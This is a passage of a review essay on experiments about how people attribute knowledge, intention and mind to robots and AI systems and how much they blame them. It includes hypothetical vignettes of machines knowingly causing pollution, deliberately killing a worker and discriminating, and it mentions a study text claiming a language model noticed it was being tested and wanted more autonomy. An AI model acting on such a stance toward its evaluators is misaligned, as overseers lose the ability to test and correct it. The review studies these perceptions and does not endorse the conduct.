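| Knowledge | 0.9% | 57.4%* | 0.2% |
| Desire | 0.6% | 13.2%* | 0.0% |

Participants thought the action about equally wrong whoever did it, and whether Jarvis knew mattered most. They blamed the employee and the company almost equally, and the robot less. Stuart and Kneer fairly describe the amount of blame as "relatively similar" for all three, but the robot's lower blame was a reliable difference in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. The exception was the version in which Jarvis did not know and nobody fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants still blamed it above the midpoint of the scale on average.

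Average desire ratings were below the middle of the scale for every agent, even when Jarvis knew the danger. Participants therefore did not see the robot as malicious. They blamed it for going ahead despite what it knew, much as they blamed the employee.

Stuart and Kneer chose at random which participants would read "Jarvis knows this", so the sentence itself must have caused the extra blame. This is good evidence that people blame a robot more if they accept that it knew, but because the story told them it knew, the result is only weak evidence that they would conclude this by themselves. Participants who agreed that the robot knew may have been remembering what they had read. Stuart and Kneer note that the answers could serve as a check that the manipulation had worked.

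### Less blame after a worse outcome

Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer had not expected this, and they call it the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when people have been hurt, participants want to find a human who can answer for it, so they play down the robot's guilt. When rain has prevented any harm, in their view, nobody has to answer for it, so participants have no such reason to avoid blaming the robot.

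If they are right, people do the opposite of scapegoating when the harm is serious. The finding also fits badly with the idea that people who see a victim will assume a culprit with a guilty mind. When people fell ill, participants thought the knowing robot knew less than the knowing employee, but they saw no such difference when nobody fell ill. The idea could still hold if participants saw Shill & Co. as a better culprit. They may have, but the experiment did not ask about the company, so it cannot show whether they blamed it instead.

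The effect itself is also doubtful. The drop in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it did not know. Kneer and Stuart then ran a second experiment with almost the same story, in which the robot always knew of the risk, and the outcome had no reliable effect on how much people blamed the robot. The first experiment does show that people blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when harm followed.

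### Knowing, and "knowing" in quotation marks

After the main questions, participants saw the story again with four statements on one screen and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements were that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" he would (with the word in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would.

In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would be reluctant to say that a robot really knew. If so, participants who read about the robot should have agreed less with the plain "knew" than with "had information", and those who read about the employee should not have. But the preference for one wording over another was about the same for robots, humans and companies. Stuart and Kneer concluded that people were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as only a metaphor, and took this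 as support for the strong version of their hypothesis.

They later wrote that participants "mostly refused" the option, but participants didn't have to choose between the four statements and could agree with all of them. Anyone who thinks that Jarvis knew will also agree that he had information. Among people who read about the robot, ratings of the plain and the quoted "knew" were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is partly because about half of them had read that the robot did not know, and presumably disagreed with both. Participants may also have overlooked the quotation marks or failed to see what they meant.

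A more basic difficulty is the meaning of "know". If participants use the word for any machine that has the relevant information, then "the robot knew" is literally true in their sense, and they have no reason to retract it. Sandis and Harper believe the meaning of "thinking" has already widened in this way, and some of Friedman and Millett's students used "decide" just as loosely.

So the experiment counts against the idea that people are embarrassed to say a robot "knew" something and will switch to more cautious wording when offered it. It doesn't show that they think a robot knows things as a person does. Researchers could learn more by requiring participants to pick the single most accurate wording, or by asking whether the robot understood what poisoned water does to people.

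### How much a robot has to understand

The second experiment came closer to that last question. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, again told 347 people about Jarvis and the fertiliser, but now Jarvis was always a robot, and always aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. They varied how sophisticated it was:

- The simplest robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health. It could interact with people only in limited ways and had no understanding of their minds.
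- The middle robot had the concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking.
- The most sophisticated robot could also "grasp" human emotions by linking them to its own states, for example distress to a low battery.

Participants thought the simplest robot was much less reckless than the other two, and they blamed it much less. They did not distinguish reliably between the middle robot and the one with something like emotions. This fits the link that Gray, Gray and Wegner found between deserving punishment and mental agency.

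Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot has to understand other minds before people will blame it. But the middle robot differed from the simplest one in several ways. It also knew what pollution was, and that alone seems enough to explain the result, because nobody can knowingly risk polluting the water without having the concept of pollution. The story about the simplest robot was a little odd for the same reason, since it described the robot as aware of a risk of something it had no concept of. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a robot that understands pollution and illness but knows nothing about what people think.

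Participants thought all three robots' actions were about equally wrong. Some must therefore have thought it was wrong for the simplest robot to use the fertiliser but not blamed it much. Semler's distinction between agents that can act wrongly and agents that can be responsible allows for this, though participants may only have meant that using the fertiliser was a bad idea.

The experiment also asked participants to judge the company, Shill & Co. Kneer and Stuart write that a more sophisticated robot shifts blame away from its user, but the effect on the company's blame narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants did think the company less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when it used one of the two more capable robots. They rated the company and the robot separately, so they weren't dividing a fixed total between them. They may have been judging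 how careful the company was rather than scapegoating the robot. A farm is more careless if it lets a machine with no concept of pollution choose its fertiliser than if it uses one that understands the danger, and people can reasonably judge it more harshly for that, whatever they think of the machine.

### Lies and puppets

Kneer also studied the intention to deceive, a mental state that is harder to reduce to having information. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, as Stuart and Kneer summarise it, people were as willing to attribute lies and deceptive intentions to robots as to humans, and blamed both to similar degrees. When a broken fuel gauge reads "full", it gives false information, but people don't say it lied, because lying ordinarily requires an intention to deceive. People who say that a robot lied therefore seem to mean more than that its output was faulty.

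However, people who say a robot knew something may mean it only within the story. Readers of a fable agree that the fox deceived the crow, and may think badly of the fox, without believing anything about the morals of real foxes.

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argue that people know a social robot is a machine but interpret it as depicting an agent, and then deal with the agent it depicts. They compare this to watching a ventriloquist's dummy. A man in the audience may answer the dummy back and say afterwards that it insulted him, but if he is really offended he will complain to the ventriloquist.

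On this view, "the robot knew" can be a sincere statement about a character without being a belief about the machine. This would explain why students could argue with Robovie about the score and later deny that it had emotions, and how people can attribute beliefs to a robot while denying that it has a mind. Any blame they expressed would be directed at the character, and they could still hold the people behind the robot responsible for what the machine did.

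The ventriloquist comparison is less convincing for machines that act without a script. The ventriloquist chose every word, so the offended man knows whom to blame. If a robot has learned to do something nobody intended, there may be no person who chose the action, and people might then treat the machine itself as the one that acted. Losing a real $20 to Robovie also differs from hearing an insult in a show, because the money is still gone after the show ends.

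In replies published with the article, the philosophers Walter Veit and Heather Browning argued that Dennett's design and intentional stances could help explain how people treat the same robot as both an artefact and an agent. Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao distinguished the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions. Only the second is about psychology, and the experiments with Jarvis cannot test it, because someone who believes that robots have knowledge and someone playing along with a story would both agree that Jarvis knew.

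### Measurements with language models

Unlike robots in photographs and short stories, language models can reply to people and explain what they meant. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The tools video took the design stance and explained what the models are suited for, while the companion video took the intentional stance and described them as having agency and intentions. The presentation affected which mental capacities participants then said the models have. Talking about a machine in mental terms may therefore be more than harmless shorthand, because it can change what listeners say they believe.

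Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used a less direct measure. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges in which one person says, for example, "I ate fried chicken all day today" and receives the reply "You ate so healthily!" Half the participants believed the replies came from another person, and the other half believed the same replies came from an AI companion. Anyone who takes such a reply as irony assumes that the speaker meant something by the mismatch between the reply and the facts.

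Afterwards, participants classified the mismatched replies as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else. Excluding answers of "something else", they took about 75% of the human's replies as irony and 16% as misunderstandings, compared with 56% and 40% for the AI companion. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain showed a similar difference. Ironic replies produced a larger response than literal ones about half a second after the key word. Researchers associate this response with rethinking what a speaker meant. The increase was smaller for the AI companion, but still present.

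Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt only a partial intentional stance towards AI. Their results show that people are more reluctant to credit an AI than a person with a deliberate joke. But "misunderstanding" is also a mental word. People who say that the AI misunderstood a remark about fried chicken may be attributing a mistaken belief to it, and may doubt its competence more than its mind. The difference still matters for blame, because a person who makes a sarcastic comment about somebody's diet has been rude on purpose, while an AI that misunderstood has made a mistake. On the path model, people would then ask whether the AI could have avoided it.

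Whether people are right to attribute beliefs to language models is a separate question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. The probabilities that models stated in words were fairly good measures of belief for this purpose, especially in highly capable models. By Dennett's standard, then, someone who says that a capable model believes something may be literally right, but would still need a further reason to blame the model.

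## Experiments on whether seeing a mind in a machine causes blame, 2018 to 2025

People who readily say that a machine knows or wants things may not blame it more than others do. The simplest test is to ask the same people how much of a mind they see in a machine and how much they blame it. Joo reports that Shank and DeSanti did this in 2018 with moral failures by real AI systems, and that people who saw more of a mind in a system also blamed it more. But Shank and DeSanti measured perceived mind without varying it, so they could not show that it caused the blame.

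Joo's first study had the same limitation but gives a better idea of the size of the link. The 180 participants each read three of five cases based on real incidents. In one, an AI photo organiser called Mia labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI system puts high-status staff ahead of others for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants then divided responsibility, on average giving 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

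Participants who rated the AI's mind one point higher on a 7-point scale gave it about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility on average, a large difference when the average share was 8%. The link remained when Joo controlled for how harmful and disgusting participants found the incident and how familiar they were with AI, so these factors probably do not explain it. But few participants saw much of a mind in the systems. The average ratings were 2.5 for mental agency and 1.6 for experience, on scales that started at 1.

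### A name, a dog and a guitar

In Joo's second study, 163 participants blamed Tay, the AI system with a dog, more than a nameless program. They did not blame the programmer, the company or the government any less. The average ratings for all three were slightly higher in Tay's case, but the differences were not reliable.

The study varied Tay's name, dog and hobbies together, and it also described the wrong differently to each group. In the vaccine case, one group read that "Tay determined the order" in which a university vaccinated its medical workers. The other group read that the program "was used to determine the order", which implies that somebody was using it. Participants may have blamed Tay more simply because the story presented Tay as the one who decided.

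*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes earlier experiments that leave a similar doubt. Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one for a failure. But Kim and Hinds found that people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. Perceived autonomy might therefore raise blame without people seeing more of a mind in the robot.

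The stories in Joo's first two studies showed only the AI doing anything, a weakness that the third study removed by also describing what the other parties did. A company, Videy, planned and paid for an AI that selects videos for children, a programmer named Hana developed it, and a management team made the final decisions together with the algorithm. The AI then showed violent videos to young viewers, including a three-year-old girl. Half of the 101 participants read that the AI was called Tony, liked to play the guitar, had "situational awareness" and could "make intentional decisions".

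The story about Tony explicitly described the AI as making intentional decisions. One question about the AI's mind was how far it could make such decisions, so participants who had read the story could have answered by repeating it, but they mostly did not. The description persuaded them only a little: they rated Tony's mental agency at 3.5 on average, below the middle of the scale, compared with 2.8 for the unnamed AI.

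Tony received 0.35 standard deviations more of the responsibility than the unnamed AI, and the company received 0.34 less. Joo used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Both results passed, but neither would have passed the more common two-sided test. Participants also varied widely. Tony's average share was 10%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Since nobody could give a negative share, most participants must have given Tony little and a few must have given it a lot.

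The second study is better evidence that humanlike details increase blame because it used a two-sided test and separate ratings. However, it does not show whether participants blamed Tay because they saw a mind in it.

### A label and a better robot

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, made a much smaller change. Participants read about accidents in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" injured someone. In one accident, a metal rod that the device was moving pierced the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car factory. The study used 24 such settings, and only the label differed within each. The stories gave no information about what the device had chosen or what was going on inside it.

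The 145 participants in the first study rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines on mental agency and blamed the robots 0.29 points more, on 7-point scales. A second study with 143 people produced almost the same differences. These effects are small but notable for a change of label, and they held across settings as different as surgery and cleaning.

In Dawtry and Callan's mediation analysis of the first study, each additional point of perceived mental agency was associated with 0.57 points more blame. Perceived mental agency accounts for about 0.15 points of the increase in blame, roughly half the total effect. The rest may have come from the word "autonomous". Some of the increase may not have been blame in the strict sense, because one of the three questions asked whether the device had caused the accident.

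Participants in both studies rated the device's mind after reading about the injury, so their blame could have influenced those ratings. Dawtry and Callan did not test this possibility, but thought it unlikely because earlier research had shown that perceived mental states affect blame. Their third study was better suited to ruling it out. The 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot called ABTAC and rated its mental agency before they knew of any harm. They then read about a military raid in which the robot fired its machine gun, in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl died.

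Half of the participants read about a more sophisticated version of ABTAC, with better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human oversight. They rated its mental agency higher than the other half rated the simpler version's (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95). Across both groups, people who saw more mental agency in the robot also blamed it more (a correlation of 0.39). Anger about the girl's death cannot explain this correlation, because participants rated the robot's mind before learning of it.

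This is some of the best evidence that seeing more mental agency in a machine leads people to blame it more, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Less human oversight means more autonomy. Better sensors may also make a mistake harder to excuse, whether or not they make the robot seem to have more of a mind. For example, we would expect a car with a working reversing camera to avoid a bollard that a car without one might hit, even if we didn't think the camera gave the car a mind.

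Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, varied what people saw a robot do. They drew on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory that people judge a failure more harshly if it seems to come from lack of effort rather than lack of ability. For example, a student who fails a test after a week of parties gets less sympathy than one who fails after studying hard. The 63 participants watched seven videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at tasks. In one version of a task, NAO drops a toy giraffe on the way to a box, and in the other it grips the giraffe properly and then throws it away.

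Participants who saw the apparent lack of effort rated the robot higher on mental agency (2.80 against 2.12 on a 5-point scale) and blamed it more, though still not much (2.04 against 1.55). The difference in blame disappeared when van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable participants found the robot. Surprise may therefore have led people both to see a mind in NAO and to blame it. It is also doubtful that the videos showed a lack of effort. Throwing a giraffe across the room looks more like disobedience, and if participants saw it that way, the study compared an apparently intentional act with an accident.

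### Planning or feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey suggested that blame depends on mental agency and not on experience. Dawtry and Callan's results fit this theory. In their second study, people rated both robots and machines close to the bottom of the scale for experience, so experience could not explain why they blamed robots more. But this shows only that people can blame something they think has no feelings, not what would happen if they thought it had some.

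Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their first experiment, 276 people read about George, a factory robot that crushes a worker called Lucy to death. In one version, George has learned that he works faster without her and kills her intentionally. In another, he malfunctions, fails to recognise her and kills her by accident. A third version gives no information about his intent.

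Participants blamed George more for the intentional killing than for the accident (4.35 against 2.93 on a 7-point scale) and would punish him more severely for it (56 against 30 on a scale from 0 to 100). They also rated him higher on both mental agency and experience when the killing was intentional. When Sullivan and Fosso Wamba entered both ratings into a mediation analysis, only experience explained part of the difference in blame. The same was true in a second experiment, in which George merely cut Lucy's finger. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba concluded that seeing experience in an AI system, not mental agency, makes people treat it as a moral agent.

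Participants rated George's mental agency almost the same in the intentional version and in the version that did not mention his intentions, but they blamed him more in the intentional version. So people can blame two robots differently even when they attribute similar mental agency to them.

But Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's measure of mental agency covered remembering, recognising someone, reasoning and communicating. It left out planning, self-control and intention, which matter most in the path model of blame. Participants had also read in every version of the story that George was highly intelligent, took commands and could recognise faces and voices, which already answered some of the questions. Those who read about the fatal accident also learned that he had failed to recognise Lucy, which would lower his score for recognising people without necessarily showing that he had less of a mind.

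The experience score has a similar problem because it included being conscious and having a personality as well as feelings such as anger and pleasure. A robot that kills a colleague to speed up its work may seem to have an unpleasant personality, and people could give it a higher score for that reason without believing that it can suffer. The story of the intentional killing also said it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which invited participants to consider whether he had feelings at all.

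Sullivan and Fosso Wamba varied George's intentions but only measured how much of a mind participants saw in him. Their third experiment suggests that his intentions mattered whatever participants thought of his mind. In it, George disrupted production and cost the company about 20% of its profit for the quarter, either on purpose or because of a malfunction. Participants' ratings of his mental agency and experience did not differ reliably between the two versions, but they blamed him much more when he acted on purpose.

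The table shows how much each experiment raised perceived mind and how much it raised blame on the machine. All figures are points on 7-point scales. Question wording differed between studies, so the comparison is rough.

| Experiment | What changed | Mental agency | Experience | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, study 2 | Program or Tay | +0.81 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| Dawtry and Callan, study 1 | Machine or autonomous robot | +0.27 | not measured | +0.29 |
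| Dawtry and Callan, study 3 | Simpler or more sophisticated robot | +1.09 | not measured | +0.58 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, experiment 1 | Accidental or intentional killing | +0.77 | +0.83 | +1.42 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, experiment 2 | Accidental or intentional cut | +0.50 | +0.88 | +2.30 |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, experiment 3 | Accidental or intentional disruption | +0.33 (not reliable) | +0.25 (not reliable) | +1.20 |

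The largest increases in perceived mind did not bring the largest increases in blame. The more sophisticated military robot gained the most perceived mental agency, but its blame rose less than half as much as George's did when he disrupted production on purpose. What people think a machine intended in a particular case seems to matter more than what they think it can do in general. The path model predicts this, since it makes blame depend on the intention behind the act.

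Joo's first study offers some independent, though only correlational, evidence that perceived experience matters. When both parts of perceived mind were in the same analysis, each additional point of experience was associated with about 4.1 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with only about 1 percentage point for mental agency. In van der Woerdt and Haselager's study, mental agency had the stronger correlation with blame, but the two parts were so closely correlated (0.85) that participants may hardly have distinguished between them.

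Researchers also disagree about which capacities count as mental agency and which as experience. Joo counted awareness of one's surroundings as mental agency, while Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, counted being aware of things as experience. They also counted telling right from wrong as mental agency, so their measure, like the original survey's, includes a judgment about moral agency. Researchers may therefore disagree about whether planning or feeling matters partly because they label capacities differently.

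The evidence that experience, or the capacity to feel, affects blame is weaker in studies that describe machines as having it. Kneer and Stuart found no reliable difference in blame between a robot that understood people and one that also had something like emotions. Zhang and colleagues varied perceived mental agency and experience separately and also found that agency mattered more, but they measured how wrong an action seemed, not how much blame the machine deserved.

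### Accidents and deliberate wrongs

A study by Zhang and colleagues complicates the claim that seeing a mind increases blame. Its 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions gave the machines every combination of high or low mental agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was in each of nine incidents. In one, she digs up a building site and destroys a grave she had not noticed. In another, she gives female employees lower raises than equally good male ones.

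The researchers converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1 and looked for equations that predicted wrongness (*W*) from harm (*H*) and intention (*I*). After dropping the terms that were not consistently reliable, they obtained one equation for machines with low mental agency and one for machines with high mental agency, which they compared with the equation for humans:

- Low-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*
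- High-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*
- Human: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*

The term *HI* is harm multiplied by intention, so it is large only if an action is both harmful and intentional. Harm adds more to wrongness if the high-agency machine or the human meant to cause it, but intention makes no such difference for the low-agency machine.

Suppose participants give an action 0.9 for harm. If it looks like an accident, they might give it 0.1 for intention, and if it looks deliberate, 0.9. The equations then predict the following ratings of wrongness:

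| | Harmful accident | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low-agency machine | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| High-agency machine | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Human | 0.40 | 0.86 |

People judge the high-agency machine more harshly than the low-agency one for deliberate harm, but less harshly for an accident. In both cases, they judge the high-agency machine almost as they would a human. The equations for the two machines predict equal judgments at an intention rating of about 0.53. The median intention rating in the experiment was only 0.2, so more mental agency made most of the actions seem less wrong.

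This makes sense if people accept excuses for a machine only when it has something like a mind. "She didn't mean to" excuses Alice only if she can intend things. If she is just a faulty device, people have little to judge except the damage.

The result seems to conflict with Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blamed autonomous robots more than machines for accidents. The studies used different measures, and an accident may seem less wrong even if somebody deserves blame for carelessness. They also made different comparisons. A factory machine is hardly a candidate for blame, so calling it an autonomous robot may make it one. Zhang and colleagues gave all their machines a woman's name and jobs such as police officer, so participants may already have been treating even the simplest ones as agents. Having more of a mind could then excuse a machine. This would also fit Waytz, Heafner and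 Epley's finding that people blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car but more than an ordinary car.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that experience does not affect moral judgments of machines is weaker than their evidence that mental agency does. In their simpler analysis, participants judged machines with more experience slightly more harshly for causing harm. This effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for stable differences between participants, so they left experience out of the equations. They also suggest that particular feelings, such as guilt or remorse, might matter even if experience in general does not.

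### Whether anyone else gets less blame

When participants judge each party separately, a machine's apparent mind mostly does not lead them to excuse the company. In Dawtry and Callan's work, participants blamed the manager responsible for safety as much when a robot caused the injury as when a machine did. In the military case, participants blamed the commanding officer almost equally for deploying the sophisticated robot and the simple one (5.02 and 5.03). They blamed the robot's operator slightly less when the robot was sophisticated, but the difference was not reliable.

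Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that blame could even rise for everyone at once. The developers' average punishment rose from 58 out of 100 when George cut Lucy's finger by accident to 72 when he did it on purpose, and the company's rose from 50 to 60. A robot that decides to injure a worker is arguably a worse product than one that malfunctions, which gives people reason to think worse of its makers. The exception was the fatal case, where George's intention made no reliable difference to blame for the company or the developers, which was already high. Perceiving more mind in George was at most weakly correlated with blaming them less (the largest correlation was −0.16).

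The main evidence for scapegoating therefore comes from Joo's two studies that measured responsibility in shares. In the first, each additional point of perceived mind was associated with about 3 percentage points less responsibility for the company. The fixed total alone would explain a drop of only about 1.4 points. In the third study, too, the drop was larger than the fixed total alone would explain.

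One figure in the published account of the first study appears to contradict this, but it is almost certainly a copying error. The account reports the effect of perceived experience on the company's share as +4.09, which would mean that people who saw more feeling in the AI held the company more responsible. However, the figure, its standard error and its range are identical to those for the AI's share, and the study's table shows a negative correlation between experience and the company's share (−0.23).

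Joo suggests that companies benefit because they are complicated and opaque, whereas a programmer can hardly claim that the AI acted independently. Any such benefit was limited, since the AI received less blame on average than any other party in all three studies. Even Tony received a slightly smaller share than the government, which appeared in the story only because Videy had followed its policies.

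### Weaker reactions to machines than to people

If people blame machines more when they see more of a mind in them, they should blame machines less than humans, who seem to have much more of a mind. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, had 176 people in China read about three cases of discrimination by either an AI system or a human manager. In one case, an advertising company fills four management posts, and almost all the successful applicants are men, although far more women applied.

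Participants reacted less strongly to the AI's discrimination than to the human's on all three measures. On 7-point scales, their moral judgment averaged 4.68 for the AI and 5.18 for the human. The differences were more than twice as large for moral emotion, such as anger (4.24 against 5.32), and for moral behaviour, such as willingness to punish (4.00 against 5.15).

Van der Woerdt and Haselager also found a separation between blame and anger. Their participants blamed the NAO robot more when it threw the giraffe away and were more disappointed in it, but they were not reliably angrier and no more inclined to put the robot away. When people blame machines, their judgment may often be fairly unemotional, closer to finding fault than to the resentment Strawson described.

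Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker reactions to people seeing less mental agency and experience in AI. Earlier studies they cite support more specific explanations. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that people wanted to punish a discriminating AI less because they thought it had less free will. Bigman and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt less outrage at sexist hiring by an algorithm because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice. This last explanation again concerns the reason for a particular act, not how much of a mind the algorithm has in general.

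Hu and colleagues tested mental agency directly by changing how much of it participants saw in an AI system. Some participants, before judging the system, read that the language model Claude 3 had realised that engineers were testing it, wanted "more autonomy and freedom" and seemed truly conscious. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba would have counted consciousness as experience, not mental agency, so stronger reactions after reading this text could be due to either.

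Hu and colleagues also cite Sullivan and Fosso Wamba as showing that people condemn an AI more if a story portrays it as having a greater capacity for experience. The stories actually portrayed it as acting on purpose. This error makes a correlation between experience and blame look like evidence of causation.

The name "moral deficiency effect" suggests that people ought to react to a machine as strongly as to a human, which the experiments cannot establish. If the hiring program cannot deserve blame, people are right to resent it less than a prejudiced manager, and the deficiency would be any failure to hold the company to account. Hu and colleagues worry that organisations will use AI to evade responsibility. They found that people had stronger moral reactions to AI when it was made to seem more human and their expectations of it were raised. Joo shares the worry about organisations but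 warns that a humanlike AI could make a better scapegoat. The separate ratings so far give little support to that warning, but they also give little reason to expect that people who become angrier at a humanlike hiring program will become angrier at the company using it.

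## Chatbots, AI teammates and the part played by autonomy, 2021 to 2026

Most of the machines in the blame experiments were imaginary. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have talked to a real machine that answers in fluent sentences. If these conversations persuaded them that machines have minds, the share of survey respondents who believe this should be rising.

### How many people believe that AI has a mind

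Since 2021, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked US adults whether any existing robot or AI system is sentient, defining sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". It reports that 18.1% said yes in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives 18.8% for 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives 17% for late 2024, with 45% answering no and 38% unsure. The share who thought sentient AI was possible was also about the same in 2024 as in 2021, at 35%.

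ChatGPT therefore seems to have made little difference to this belief, at least in its first two years. Ladak and colleagues add that in 2023 only about 10% of people thought ChatGPT itself was sentient, so many of the believers must have been thinking of another system.

Sentience concerns experience, however, and someone who denies that a machine can feel may still believe that it thinks. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, asked visitors to places such as fairs, shops and a museum to rate AI in general on 7-point scales. The average was 4.24 for mental agency, slightly above the midpoint, but only 2.31 for experience. The visitors then chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Some had read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", while others had read that there was no mind or emotion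 behind it. Afterwards, Jackie's average ratings across both groups were 3.92 for mental agency and 2.29 for experience. These are only loosely comparable with the earlier ratings, which concerned AI in general, but the conversation doesn't seem to have convinced many people that Jackie could feel.

Broader questions get more positive answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in more than 70 countries, found that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person could say yes because a chatbot once guessed that they were sad, even if they decided a minute later that the impression was an illusion. Views also varied by region. Between 93% and 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that begins "I will always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and goes on to deny that it is conscious, compared with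 about 20% in Southern Europe. Nearly all the experiments on blame used participants from a few rich countries, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

More recent American surveys suggest that scepticism about machine feelings remains common. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, reported in October that many Americans recognised that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, and that just under half could accurately judge its ability to deceive people. Weimer's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US adults, taken around the end of May 2026, in which three-quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions. These respondents seem to be denying that AI systems are moral agents, though some may have meant that AI makes bad decisions about ethical matters, which a moral agent can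 also do.

Surveys also give a reason for caution about the experiments. Many researchers recruit participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and these participants may see less of a mind in AI than Americans in general do. In the 2024 survey on sentience, 11% of a Prolific sample thought that sentient AI existed, compared with 17% of the nationally representative sample. The Prolific sample also scored about 5 points lower on a 100-point index of perceived mind in AI. More of its members had had a conversation with an AI (64%, against 29% of the representative sample), but neither this nor differences such as age and politics accounted for the gap, so researchers cannot easily correct for it. They can still compare two versions of a story by assigning participants to them at random.

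### Mental agency and moral agency in real systems

Ladak and colleagues collected ratings of real systems that show how closely beliefs about a system's mind go with moral judgments about it. Even the highest averages for AI systems were fairly low. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, scored highest for mental agency, at 39 out of 100, and the Tesla car scored highest for moral agency, at 55. An adult human scored 94 for moral agency.

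Among the AI systems alone, a 10-point higher rating for mental agency was associated with a 2.8-point higher rating for moral agency, and a 10-point higher rating for experience with a 2.6-point higher one. Mental agency and experience together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings.

An exploratory analysis of all 26 entities compared AI systems with the rest, which included humans, animals and objects. Each 10 extra points in ratings of mental agency were associated with about 3.6 more points of moral agency for AI systems and 4.2 more for the other entities. Each 10 extra points of experience were associated with about 1 more point of moral agency for AI systems, but with no difference for the other entities. The link between experience and moral agency in AI systems does not fit neatly with the theory that moral agency depends on mental agency alone. One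 possible explanation is that everyone assumes a cat can feel, whereas someone who thinks a chatbot can feel has an unusual view of chatbots and may hold other unusual views about them.

Cicero scored above only two other AI systems for moral agency, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have considered how much harm each system could do. A board game program has little opportunity to hurt anybody. The car, which can kill someone, scored highest, followed by a humanoid robot, Sophia, and two chatbots, Replika and Wysa, which offer companionship and mental health support and could seriously harm a vulnerable user. The wording may also have contributed, since one of the two questions measuring moral agency asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person.

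Autonomy does not explain the ranking any better than mental agency does. Participants read that the Roomba cleans floors autonomously and that the Tesla car drives under human supervision, yet the Roomba received the lowest moral agency score of any AI system, 23.

### What people infer from autonomy and from feeling

When a machine has done something wrong, perceived autonomy may still explain blame better than perceived mind does. The two overlap, since choosing a goal takes some mental agency, but a program can gain autonomy without becoming more intelligent, for example when it no longer needs permission to delete anything.

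These explanations are hard to tell apart because people tend to infer one from the other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an invented assistant called Corion to 2,702 people in four preregistered experiments (they had publicly recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance).

In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on and act completely independently. In their story, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The others read that Corion could do none of this. On a 100-point scale, the first group rated Corion's autonomy 63 points higher and its sentience about 30 points higher, although the story had not mentioned any feelings.

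The second experiment varied only whether Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing. The pleasure raised its perceived sentience by 63 points and its perceived autonomy by about 37, although nobody had told participants that it could choose anything.

In the last two experiments, participants learned about both capacities, and their inferences became much weaker. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, after accounting for the description of Corion's autonomy, the description of its feelings explained about 4% of the remaining variation in how autonomous people thought it was. So people rely more on guesswork about a capacity when the story leaves it out.
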